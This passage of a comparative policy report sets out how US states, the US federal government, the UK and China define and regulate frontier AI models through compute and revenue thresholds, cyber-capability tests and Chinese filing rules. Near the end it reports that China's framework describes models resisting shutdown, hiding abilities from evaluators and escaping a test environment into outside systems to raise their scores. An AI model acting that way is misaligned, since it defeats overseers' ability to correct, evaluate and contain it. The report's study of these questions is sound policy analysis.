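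New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows that the amendment repealed the entire original article and replaced it with a new one. The new article has no cost test or distillation rule. Its definitions of foundation model, frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer are the same as California's, including the clause on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Descriptions of New York's law that mention $100 million in compute costs or $5 million for distilled models are out of date.

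After the change, New York no longer covers a distilled model trained with 7 × 10^24 operations, however capable it is. California and Illinois don't cover it either, though the European Commission could still designate it. But a developer that spends $60 million training a model with more than 10^26 operations now has duties in New York, which it wouldn't have had under the original act.

### Why the states chose the same definitions

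The governor's power to veto the bill gave her a good deal of influence over what the legislature would accept in exchange for a signature, which explains much of what happened in New York. By December 2025 New York also had a finished California statute to copy, and the concessions that business groups had won in Sacramento came with it. The original RAISE Act allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The amended act lowers those limits to $1 million and $3 million.

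Hostility from the federal government gave the states another reason to align their rules. Hochul signed the act soon after the White House issued an order threatening states with lawsuits and the loss of broadband funding over their AI laws. One complaint about state laws is that companies face conflicting rules, and it is weaker if the rules match. MultiState had suggested in October 2025 that coordination between California and New York could strengthen both laws against such challenges.

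Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same threshold of 10^26 operations and the same $500 million revenue test. In New York, the penalty for failing to file a disclosure statement applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model", but the act defines only large frontier *developers*. The Illinois drafters seem to have copied this error, since their corresponding penalty uses the same undefined term.

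Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a common regulatory model. That is accurate for coverage. With minor exceptions, a developer that knows its compute and revenue can work out its status once and apply the answer in all three states.

### What still differs

The states vary more in what they require of a covered developer.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
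|---|---|---|---|
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Disclosure statement that a large developer must file | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit of large developers | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty for large developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | Yes | Not in this act | Yes |

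Most of these differences are easy to manage, because a developer can follow the strictest rule everywhere. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours meets the deadline in all three states, though each state also requires it to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It still has to send separate reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, to an office in New York's Department of Financial Services, and to the emergency management agency and the attorney general in Illinois.

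The audit in Illinois is a larger addition. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it follows the act's rules on frameworks, risk summaries and truthful statements. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. A company that passes $500 million in revenue after the audit requirement takes effect has 90 days before it applies to them. Illinois also gives developers until 2028 to publish a framework, though incident reporting starts in 2027.

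A few differences do affect who is covered. New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts accredited colleges and universities there when they do academic research on AI. New York and Illinois exclude government bodies from their definitions of "person", while California's chapter doesn't define the word. Illinois defines a frontier developer as someone who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model with enough computing power, but omits California's reference to the computing power the developer intends to use. That omission might let a company a few days into a large run argue that it isn't yet covered, but the argument is weak because the definition expressly includes those who have only started training.

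All three laws provide for accepting compliance with federal incident-reporting rules that are at least substantially equivalent to their own. Illinois goes furthest, letting a developer satisfy the whole act by following a suitable federal law that also requires independent audits. None of the three laws has a similar provision for the rules of another state or a foreign government.

### How the definitions can change

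California's legislature expected its definitions to go out of date, so SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the terms "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year and recommend changes. The legislature must pass a new law to adopt any of them.

Earlier proposals gave officials more power to change the definitions. California's *SB 1047* would have required the Government Operations Agency to update the definition of a covered model every year by regulation, with approval from a new Board of Frontier Models. An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer, but lawmakers removed that power in the same effort to satisfy opponents. As a result, the definitions are predictable but slow to change.

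The *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* requires the California Department of Technology to consider thresholds in international standards and federal rules, and to align with a federal definition as far as that fits the act's purposes. The department should also prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that a developer can apply before training.

These preferences favour training compute over capability tests. The Assembly committee still expected that the department might recommend criteria based on capabilities, because more efficient training could reduce the compute needed for a dangerous model. Bommasani and colleagues had asked for a procedure that could both update the threshold and replace the measure it uses.

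The department accepted public comments until the start of June 2026. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official register of agency reports. In August 2026, the register showed nothing filed.

On 18 November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency recommended much stricter duties, including safety standards set by the state, continuing independent oversight and the power to order an emergency shutdown. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes the standards as applying to all AI companies. Taken literally, that would go far beyond the present definition of a frontier developer.

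On 7 December, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill that would turn SB 53 into the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review and Enforcement Act. In *RTFB*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who supports the bill, says its main changes would place evaluators inside the companies, strengthen enforcement and lower the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations.

That would give California the same figure as the EU, a large step towards a common definition. The two laws would still classify some models differently unless California also adopted the EU's rules on counting, rebuttal and designation.

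A lower threshold in California would also end the agreement among the states. New York's office will start publishing yearly reports in 2028 and the Illinois agency in 2029, and each will include any updates it recommends to its own state's act. Neither agency has express power to change the threshold, so both legislatures would have to vote again. Until they did, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be a frontier model in California but not in New York or Illinois.

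## The United Kingdom and the US federal government: descriptions and government testing

Neither British law nor US federal law has a compute threshold for frontier models. Both governments describe these models by what they can do, and test them by arrangement with the companies that build them. Britain has published its description, but no legal duty depends on it. The US federal government has an official term, "covered frontier model", but keeps the criteria for it secret.

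### The British description

The British government hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. For the summit, it defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can do many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there that slightly widened the definition to include specialised AI with comparably harmful capabilities.

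The word "today's" keeps the description current without amendment. In November 2023 the most advanced public model was GPT-4, and a new model that only equalled GPT-4 would be far from the frontier in late 2026. But the description includes no method for comparing a model with the most advanced ones. If a model writes software as well as the best one but does much worse at biology, whether it matches the best one depends on which tests the assessor chooses.

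A model can also drop out of the category without becoming safer. A model that can help an amateur make a weapon in 2026 can still do so in 2028, after newer models have surpassed it.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies adopted nearly the same description in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They applied it to "models or systems", which includes products that connect a model to other tools. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to decide for themselves which risks would be intolerable. Twenty companies have signed, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), the think tank CSIS's comparison of nine sets of rules and proposals for frontier AI. The comparison ranks the Seoul commitments among the least demanding.

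The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities uses a very similar comparison, but the European Commission can classify a model against its provider's wishes. Under the Seoul commitments, each company judges whether its own model is at the frontier, and no authority can overrule it.

### How the AI Security Institute chooses models

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests models for dangerous capabilities. In the institute's founding paper, the government told it to focus on the most advanced AI, including openly available models, but did not set a compute threshold.

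The institute can choose which models it wants to examine, but it needs the developer's consent to see one before release. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that AISI is not a regulator. It said that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that AISI will see new models early or hear about incidents, or that a company will act if AISI's assessment is less favourable than the company's own.

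An AISI test therefore isn't a legal classification. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute recently found two OpenAI tools could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours. That is strong evidence of what the tools can do, but it creates no duty under British law. If another developer declined to share an equally capable model, AISI couldn't test it until it was released to the public.

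### The promised British bill

In the King's Speech of July 2024, which sets out the government's planned laws, the new Labour government said it would seek to legislate for developers of "the most powerful artificial intelligence models", as UKTN (2024) reported. It didn't say how it would identify those models. The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill, according to SCL's *King’s Speech 2026* (2026).

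Ministers have since moved further away from legislation. In September 2026 a government spokesperson said that nobody should assume the existing rules would always be sufficient, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). But by December the government planned to seek an international agreement first, through its 2027 G20 presidency, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected both a frontier AI law and compulsory testing before release. The government has published no draft bill, so Britain has no proposed statutory definition to compare with other countries' definitions.

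Reynolds argued that Britain could lose access to the newest models if it passed a law. Constantin reports that officials also fear AISI could lose its early access to American tools if Britain created a new regulator. Some evidence supports the broader concern about access to models. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the Centre for the Governance of AI found companies had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK and 11 percent in the EU, compared with the United States. But the EU still received most models on time despite its binding law, and Britain had delays without one. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee, says Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

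Another bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, could give the government some power over AI developers without defining frontier models. The bill mainly concerns essential services and their digital suppliers, but on 19 October 2026 the government tabled an amendment to help it find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Ministers would set the details in secondary legislation after consulting industry.

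Smith, who opposes the clause, reads it much more broadly. She argues that if an energy company or data centre uses a model, the government could treat the model's developer as a critical supplier, inspect it and require tests, wherever the developer is based. On that reading, coverage would depend on who uses the model, so the law could cover a modest model used in a power station but not a much stronger one that no such organisation uses.

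Members of both Houses have also tried to bring AI into the bill. Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to one of its definitions, to find out whether the bill already covered generative AI models, according to a list of amendments from the UK Parliament. Alex Sobel, an MP, proposed emergency powers over data centres and AI models in the UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*. A minister could use these powers only with reasonable grounds to believe that AI in a data centre had helped to compromise a computer network. The bill was still going through Parliament in late November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

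### "Covered frontier models" in Washington

The Trump administration initially opposed new AI rules, but Anthropic's Mythos model led it to change its approach. CSIS reports that Mythos, which had a restricted release in April 2026, could find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems without human help. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which introduced the term "covered frontier model". The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the order the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier AI before deployment.

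The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not describe such a model. It gave officials 60 days to develop the classified cyber tests, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how well a model must do on them to qualify. A model's skill at designing viruses or manipulating voters counts only if it affects the model's results on the cyber tests.

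The order also called for a voluntary framework with three parts. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model. If it is, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The government and the developer then choose together which partners get early access. Under the order's text, the 30 days end when the first outside partners receive the model, although news reports often describe them as running up to the public release.

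The public knows who sets the threshold and that it concerns cyber capability, but not the test questions or the score needed to qualify. According to a critical article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it (*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026). The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release it in early November (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

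The Center for American Progress says the British description fits covered frontier models best, but the order doesn't use that wording. The two categories could differ a good deal. A model that equals the leading models at everything except hacking might fit the British description but miss the NSA's threshold. Because the order doesn't require a covered model to be general-purpose, a specialised hacking model might meet the threshold without fitting the British description.

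A separate civilian body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, also tests models before release. According to CSIS, it has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The agreements cover only the companies that have signed them, so a new laboratory with an equally powerful model isn't automatically included.

### Export controls on two named models

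On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Department of Commerce used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. According to CSIS, the directive blocked access for anyone who wasn't a US citizen. The Center for American Progress says the public lost access altogether. An online service can't easily check every user's citizenship, so a ban on non-citizens can amount to a ban on general release. The models returned on 1 July, as Lawfare reported in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

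The government could issue the directive without defining frontier models. Export controls restrict the transfer of particular goods, software and technology to foreigners, and the department can tell an individual company that it needs a licence for a particular item. The directive named two models, so nobody had to decide whether they belonged to a wider class. It also came well before the order's 60-day deadline for defining such a class.

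OpenAI's next release followed a similar course without a formal directive. On 26 June the company launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to limit access. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

The order expressly rules out using its frontier-model provisions to create a mandatory licensing system. The Center for American Progress argues that such a system now exists anyway, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. The argument is persuasive about the pressure companies face, but two cases in one month are too few to show which future models the government would hold back. A developer planning a release has to watch both the secret cyber threshold and the government's willingness to act against a named model that nobody has classified.

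### The definitions in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed more conventional definitions. In early June 2026, they released a bipartisan discussion draft that would create a federal framework and temporarily override some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). This was probably the draft known as the Great American AI Act. A discussion draft has no legal force, and its sponsors use it to collect comments before introducing a bill.

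Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, went further in July with the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its definition of a frontier model nearly matches the one in the three state laws, including the 10^26-operation threshold. But it divides developers differently, by combining revenue with spending on AI.

| | State laws: large developer | FRONTIER Act: large developer | FRONTIER Act: very large developer |
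|---|---|---|---|
| Gross revenue | More than $500 million | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development | No test | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Period measured | Previous calendar year | Previous 36 months | Previous 36 months |

All the amounts include affiliates, and under the bill a developer must meet both the revenue test and the spending test. An independent laboratory that earns $400 million a year and has spent $3 billion on AI over three years isn't a large frontier developer under the state laws, but it would be one under the bill. The reverse would be true of a small laboratory owned by a retailer with $10 billion in annual revenue if the whole group had spent only $600 million on AI. The spending test therefore fixes part of the problem with revenue tests, which can miss laboratories that spend heavily on powerful models long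 before they sell much.

Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they follow it. Very large developers would also need assessments from organisations licensed by the Department of Commerce. These assessors would judge whether, given a developer's precautions, the expected benefits of its models outweigh their catastrophic risk. Under the bill, revenue and spending would be measured again on the first day of each month, so a fast-growing company could change category mid-year.

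A Commerce official could raise the compute and money thresholds by regulation, but couldn't lower them. This restriction is odd because the official would also have to take more efficient training methods into account, and greater efficiency is a reason to lower the compute threshold. If by 2029 a developer could match the abilities of a model trained with 10^26 operations using only 2 × 10^25, Congress would have to amend the law to cover the new model.

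Congress had passed neither proposal by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that haven't passed by then lapse, so supporters would have to introduce them again.

### What federal preemption would do to state definitions

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all, even where their rules wouldn't conflict with federal ones. The president can't normally repeal a state statute by executive order, so the administration has tried other methods. The December 2025 order threatened states with lawsuits and set up a task force to bring them. Pillsbury reports that the Justice Department has since joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

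Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025 but dropped it. In March 2026 the White House recommended a light federal law that would preempt state laws it considers cumbersome. CSIS argues for learning from the states first, because state and international rules already share the main duties. All nine frameworks it compared include risk assessments, steps to reduce risk and a published safety framework. They differ mostly in which companies, models and risks they cover.

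The effect on the state definitions would depend on how Congress wrote the law. If it banned states from regulating frontier developers, the definitions in California, New York and Illinois would remain in state law but would no longer trigger any duties. A temporary ban would only suspend those duties, and the definitions might be out of date when it ended. If Congress set minimum duties and let states add to them, a company would have to check its status under both federal and state law.

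If Congress adopted the FRONTIER Act's definitions and banned competing state ones, the same models would count as frontier models as now, because the compute threshold is the same. However, some developers would become subject to the heavier duties and others would no longer be. The United States would have a single definition, but California couldn't enforce the lower threshold of 10^25 that AB 1 proposes, which would match the EU's.

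### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments made directly with companies. In December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

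The commitments apply to the companies that accepted them and don't depend on a threshold for models. Microsoft, for example, has a testing agreement with CAISI but isn't among the six companies that accepted the commitments. A company that breaks a voluntary promise may face political pressure or embarrassment, but the accord doesn't create a legal duty for that company or for competitors that never joined.

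The name is misleading because the administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, while AI safety researchers usually use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human ability. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that an executive order issued on the same day told federal agencies to use the new term but left the legal definition of AI unchanged. A program that recommends films could therefore be called "Super Intelligence" in a federal document. A foreign official who took the term literally would wrongly think it covers only very powerful models.

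### Capability without a published threshold

Because the NSA's threshold depends on cyber ability, the agency could designate a small distilled model that a 10^26 compute threshold would miss. It also leaves out models that were trained with a lot of compute but perform poorly.

The standard in the British description rises as the leading models improve, but AISI has to build harder tests once models pass the old ones. The NSA's threshold is a fixed level of ability, so unless officials changed it, more and more models would pass it as the technology spread, including some no longer near the frontier. A fixed threshold makes sense if the purpose is to protect computer networks, but the category might then include dozens of ordinary models.

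This flexibility creates uncertainty for companies. A developer can estimate its training compute before training starts, but it can't know how the finished model will perform on tests it has never seen. The order reduces this problem by letting developers consult the government during development. This helps companies that already work with federal officials more than new or foreign firms.

The government has published neither a general description of the abilities that make a model "covered" nor a list of designated models. It could publish either one and still keep its cyber test questions secret. There are good reasons for that secrecy, because developers could train a model to pass or fail published tests, and the questions might expose weaknesses that attackers could use.

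Secrecy is a greater problem for foreign governments, which may have no way to ask about the tests. If the NSA designates a model and AISI finds it less worrying, the two agencies may disagree about the danger, or the NSA may have given the model better tools, more time or easier tasks. British officials can't tell which explanation is right unless the Americans share the tests. Compute thresholds are easier to compare because officials can read them in the statutes.

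### State rules and federal treaties

Foreign governments face another difficulty in the United States, because the states that regulate frontier developers can't make treaties. The Constitution gives that power to the president, with the consent of two thirds of the Senate. It requires states to get the consent of Congress for other binding agreements with foreign powers, although courts have allowed them some looser arrangements.

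If the EU wanted American authorities to accept its safety assessments, it could negotiate with the federal government or with the states. The federal government can make a binding promise but has no general frontier law under which to accept the assessments, while California has such a law but can't sign a treaty about it. A federal treaty could override California's rules if it took direct effect or if Congress passed a law to implement it, but a political declaration by the president couldn't.

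States can cooperate with foreign governments in less formal ways. California linked its carbon market with Quebec's, and in 2019 the Trump administration sued, arguing that the state had entered foreign affairs unlawfully. A federal court sided with California in 2020. California could also amend its statute to accept European documents without signing an agreement. But New York and Illinois would have to do the same separately, and Congress could later preempt all three.

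The same division of powers limits Britain's plan for the G20. If President Trump endorsed a common description of frontier models at the G20 in 2027, a developer in San Francisco would still have to report to California under the state's threshold of 10^26 operations, unless Congress or the California legislature changed the law.

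## China: filing of services offered to the public

China's AI rules come from national bodies and apply throughout the mainland, so the country has no equivalent of the split between California and the US federal government. A company's duties depend mainly on whether it offers a generative AI service to the public and whether that service could sway public opinion. The rules in force set no threshold for training compute or revenue, and Chinese law has no category that corresponds to "frontier model".

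### Which services the rules cover

The main text is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, or 国家网信办), the national internet regulator, issued with six other central government bodies. The measures took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 2 covers anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China.

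China's definition of generative AI covers any model or related technology that can generate content, whatever its size and however narrow its abilities. It includes apps that only generate songs from lyrics, though their models would be too narrow for the EU's rules. A company that offers its model through an API also counts as a provider, so it can't avoid the rules by letting another company run the chat interface.

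Every provider has duties such as using lawfully obtained training data, labelling generated images and video, and stopping illegal output, but Article 17 requires filing only for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization".

The Measures don't define that phrase. A 2018 regulation on online services applied it to forums, blogs, chat rooms, short videos and live streaming, and to any other service that lets people express opinions or can mobilize them to take part in particular activities. A chatbot that discusses the news with millions of people easily fits this description, but a tool that removes the background from photographs is harder to classify. A company in doubt has good reason to file, because regulators can suspend a service over a serious violation.

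Article 17 also refers providers to earlier rules on algorithmic recommendations, which have been in force since March 2022 and mainly cover software that ranks news, videos and search results. Under those rules, a provider whose service can influence opinion must file its algorithm within ten working days of starting the service. By 2026, companies had made more than 6,000 algorithm filings of various kinds, according to China Briefing, a business advisory publication. Providers file generative AI services through a separate procedure, which the CAC built on the security assessment that Article 17 requires.

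### How a company files a service

The company first assesses its own service, and a national standard specifies what to test. *TC260 National AI Standards*, a guide by the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions, lists four standards that define compliance for generative AI services, all in effect since 2025. Only the one on labelling AI-generated content is mandatory. The other three, including the one on basic service security, are "recommended". China Briefing explains that regulators often use recommended standards to judge whether a company obeys the binding rules, so in practice a company can't ignore them.

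The body behind these standards is the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, or TC260, which works under the CAC's guidance. The basic security standard grew out of a technical document that TC260 issued in February 2024. That document required three banks of test questions:

- At least 2,000 general questions cover 31 risks, from inciting subversion to discrimination and the infringement of other people's rights. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable.
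- At least 500 questions are ones the service should refuse. It must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of 300 or more.
- At least 500 questions are ones it should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history, culture and the political system. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of a sample of the same size.

The last of these stops a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse everything sensitive. The document also set a test for training data, in which reviewers read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items and must find at least 96 percent acceptable.

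The company then applies through the cyberspace office of its province or city, which handles the case before the CAC completes the filing nationally. China Briefing reports that third-party firms charge between 15,000 and 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) to prepare the paperwork. This is small compared with the cost of training even a modest model, though the company must also pay for the testing and any changes to the service.

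Article 17 doesn't say that a company must wait for permission, but in *China's “Mythos moment” is coming*, the independent researcher Hogue-Spears describes filing as a check that a service must pass before it operates publicly. Baidu, the search company, released its chatbot Ernie Bot 16 days after the Measures took effect. Officials also have a good deal of discretion. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026) warns that Chinese rules take shape through administrative interpretation, which may reduce lawsuits but increases the risk of selective enforcement.

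A lighter procedure applies to products that directly call somebody else's filed model, through an API or otherwise. The local office registers these products, and the CAC doesn't file them again. 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) gives the latest figures for both procedures.

| | Filing | Registration |
|---|---|---|
| Typical case | A company offers a service based on its own model | A company's app directly calls a model that is already filed |
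| Who completes it | The national CAC, through the local office | The local cyberspace office |
| Added in September and October 2026 | 133 | 224 |
| Total at 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Shanghai's local list alone had 211 registered services by 3 August, according to TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services, taking total to 211* (2026). Registration is for products that call a filed model directly, so a company that retrains the model on its own data can't assume that registration will be enough.

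After launch, a product must display the name of the model behind it and the filing or registration number. Providers must keep the filing up to date and help officials who inspect the service, which can mean explaining where the training data came from and how the algorithm works. In November, 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) linked to a report that the Apple Intelligence service, already on file, had completed a filing for two more uses, on tablets and laptops. That change would not matter under a compute threshold.

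The number of filings has grown quickly. Hogue-Spears counted 346 in April 2025, and China Briefing reported more than 700 by the end of that year. Most of the services on the Chinese list probably run on models that the EU would not presume to pose systemic risk, since Epoch AI had counted only about 30 models worldwide above the EU's threshold by June 2025.

### What falls outside

The Interim Measures do not apply to companies, universities and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. This exclusion applies however capable the model is.

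A start-up that releases a chatbot that talks about current affairs must assess and file it, even if the underlying model is small. Training a model with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens takes about 9 × 10^21 FLOP by the formula in the European guidelines, less than a thousandth of the EU threshold. A large laboratory that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and lets only its own engineers use it, to write software and design the next model, has nothing to file, even if the model could break into a power company's network.

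California's law, by contrast, does not cover the start-up but does cover the laboratory's internal use if the laboratory meets the revenue test.

Whether the Measures apply depends on where a service's users are, as well as on whether it is released to the public. A Chinese developer that offers a chatbot only to customers abroad isn't serving the mainland public, so the Measures don't cover the service. A foreign chatbot open to people in China is covered, and if it breaks the rules, the CAC can ask other agencies to take technical measures against it, which in practice means blocking it.

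The Measures are harder to apply to open weights, which they don't mention. A company that publishes a model's parameters for anyone to download lets others run a service with it, but doesn't necessarily run one itself. A firm that builds a public chatbot on the downloaded model is clearly a provider, but the text gives less reason to treat the original developer as one unless it also runs an app or an API. This matters because many of China's strongest models have open weights, although the leading developers usually run public services too and have to file those anyway.

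### The search for a Chinese frontier tier

*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes article reprinted by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, states that TC260's framework has a dedicated tier for advanced systems near 10^26 FLOP, but it cites no passage, and TC260's grading scheme doesn't support the claim. The article counts this tier, which would give China a category close to the American one, as support for a shared international compute band.

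The framework is a guidance document on AI risks that TC260 has published every September since 2024. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) grades risk by factors such as the setting in which people use the system, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use. The edition in force when the GCSP article appeared had the same three factors and five levels, from low to extremely serious risk, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. None of the three factors is training compute. An assessor might consider compute when judging a system's intelligence, but that would not be the same as setting a compute threshold for a tier. A small model that controls a chemical plant could therefore rank above a much larger one that drafts letters.

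The closest thing to a compute threshold is in the first edition of the framework, where TC260 (2024) recommended registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacity reached a certain threshold, without specifying the level. A later account may have turned that recommendation into a 10^26 tier, but there is no way to check this from the GCSP article.

Since then the committee has paid much more attention to the dangers that Western frontier laws address. The second edition warned that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and suggested "circuit breakers" for extreme situations where people lose control of a system (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). The third edition, published on 14 September 2026, says that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself. It describes models that refused to shut down,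 hid their abilities from evaluators, or escaped a test environment and broke into real outside systems to improve their scores. The last case closely matches the OpenAI incident at Hugging Face two months earlier.

The law professor Wen Yuheng explained in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that the AI Safety Governance Framework isn't binding but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the yearly editions as a way for the CAC to keep its influence while holding off on new binding laws.

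The framework could still lead to firmer rules. Ten days after the second edition, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risk, and in July 2026 it published a draft. The draft sorts AI applications by setting, task and level of intelligence, and places each in one of five risk levels according to how likely harm is and how bad it would be. If an application scores differently on different points, the highest level counts. According to China Briefing, the levels could later carry heavier filing or licensing duties. That would give China its own top tier, but of applications rather than models. The same model could be used in a translation app at level two and a hospital application at level five, so a foreign regulator couldn't assign the model a single Chinese level.

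### Draft laws and the Cybersecurity Law

Some Chinese scholars have proposed a category closer to the Western ones. Their 2024 draft AI law has special rules for "critical AI", which would include foundation models above a certain level of compute, parameters or use. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, lists a draft Chinese AI law with Biden's executive order and the EU's AI Act as texts that tie extra scrutiny to training compute. Belfield then writes that 10^26 FLOP has emerged as the standard figure, which readers could easily take to include the Chinese draft, but the EA Crux Project's online reference page *Compute Thresholds* lists the Chinese figure as still to be determined. The scholars' draft has no legal force, and the government dropped a comprehensive AI law from its 2025 legislative agenda in favour of pilots, standards and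 narrower rules.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has a new clause that supports AI research and computing infrastructure and calls for better ethical rules, risk monitoring and security supervision. The clause does not define a class of advanced models or give companies a test to apply to their own models. The amendments matter more for enforcement, because they raised the penalties for several kinds of violation, including those involving prohibited content.

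The newest rules apply to particular kinds of service. The latest, according to China Briefing, cover "anthropomorphic interaction", meaning AI that behaves like a person or companion. One such service was among the 133 that completed a filing in September and October. A companion app may need far less compute than a leading programming model, but it can affect its users in ways that worry regulators.

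Officials may also act on the most capable models without defining them. Hogue-Spears reports that in the summer of 2026 the Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Such restrictions would resemble Washington's export controls on Anthropic's models in June. They would cover models that the Interim Measures do not, but their purpose would be to keep the technology in China, not necessarily to make it safer.

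### Content control or a foundation for frontier safety

Evidence supports two readings of the Chinese regime. On the first, it is mainly a system for controlling what the public sees and hears. Sheehan and Singer, who study Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, write that control over politically sensitive content has been the core driver of the country's binding AI rules. The duty to file depends on influence over opinion, and Article 4 requires providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values". The Völkerrechtsblog article similarly describes the Chinese model as control of content in advance.

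The pass rates support the same conclusion. A service can fail on 100 of 1,000 answers and still meet the 90 percent requirement. That may be good enough for ordinary content, but it would be a strange test for help with biological weapons, where one complete and correct answer could be a disaster.

Hogue-Spears argues for the second reading, in which the filing system could be used to control the release of dangerous models. China already requires evidence before a service reaches the public, and officials can ask about training data and algorithms. To cover frontier risks, the CAC could add tests of hacking ability and autonomy, require a new review after a company retrains a model or connects it to new tools, and set conditions on who may use it. Hogue-Spears thinks this would need new standards but "no new legal theory". TC260's testing plans fit this idea. An official researcher in 央广网's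 *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) describes a system that combines a company's own assessment with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators.

This argument is fairly strong for a chatbot that millions of people use. The CAC has the forms, the local offices and three years of practice, and companies are used to waiting for a filing number. Britain's AISI has no comparable power over developers.

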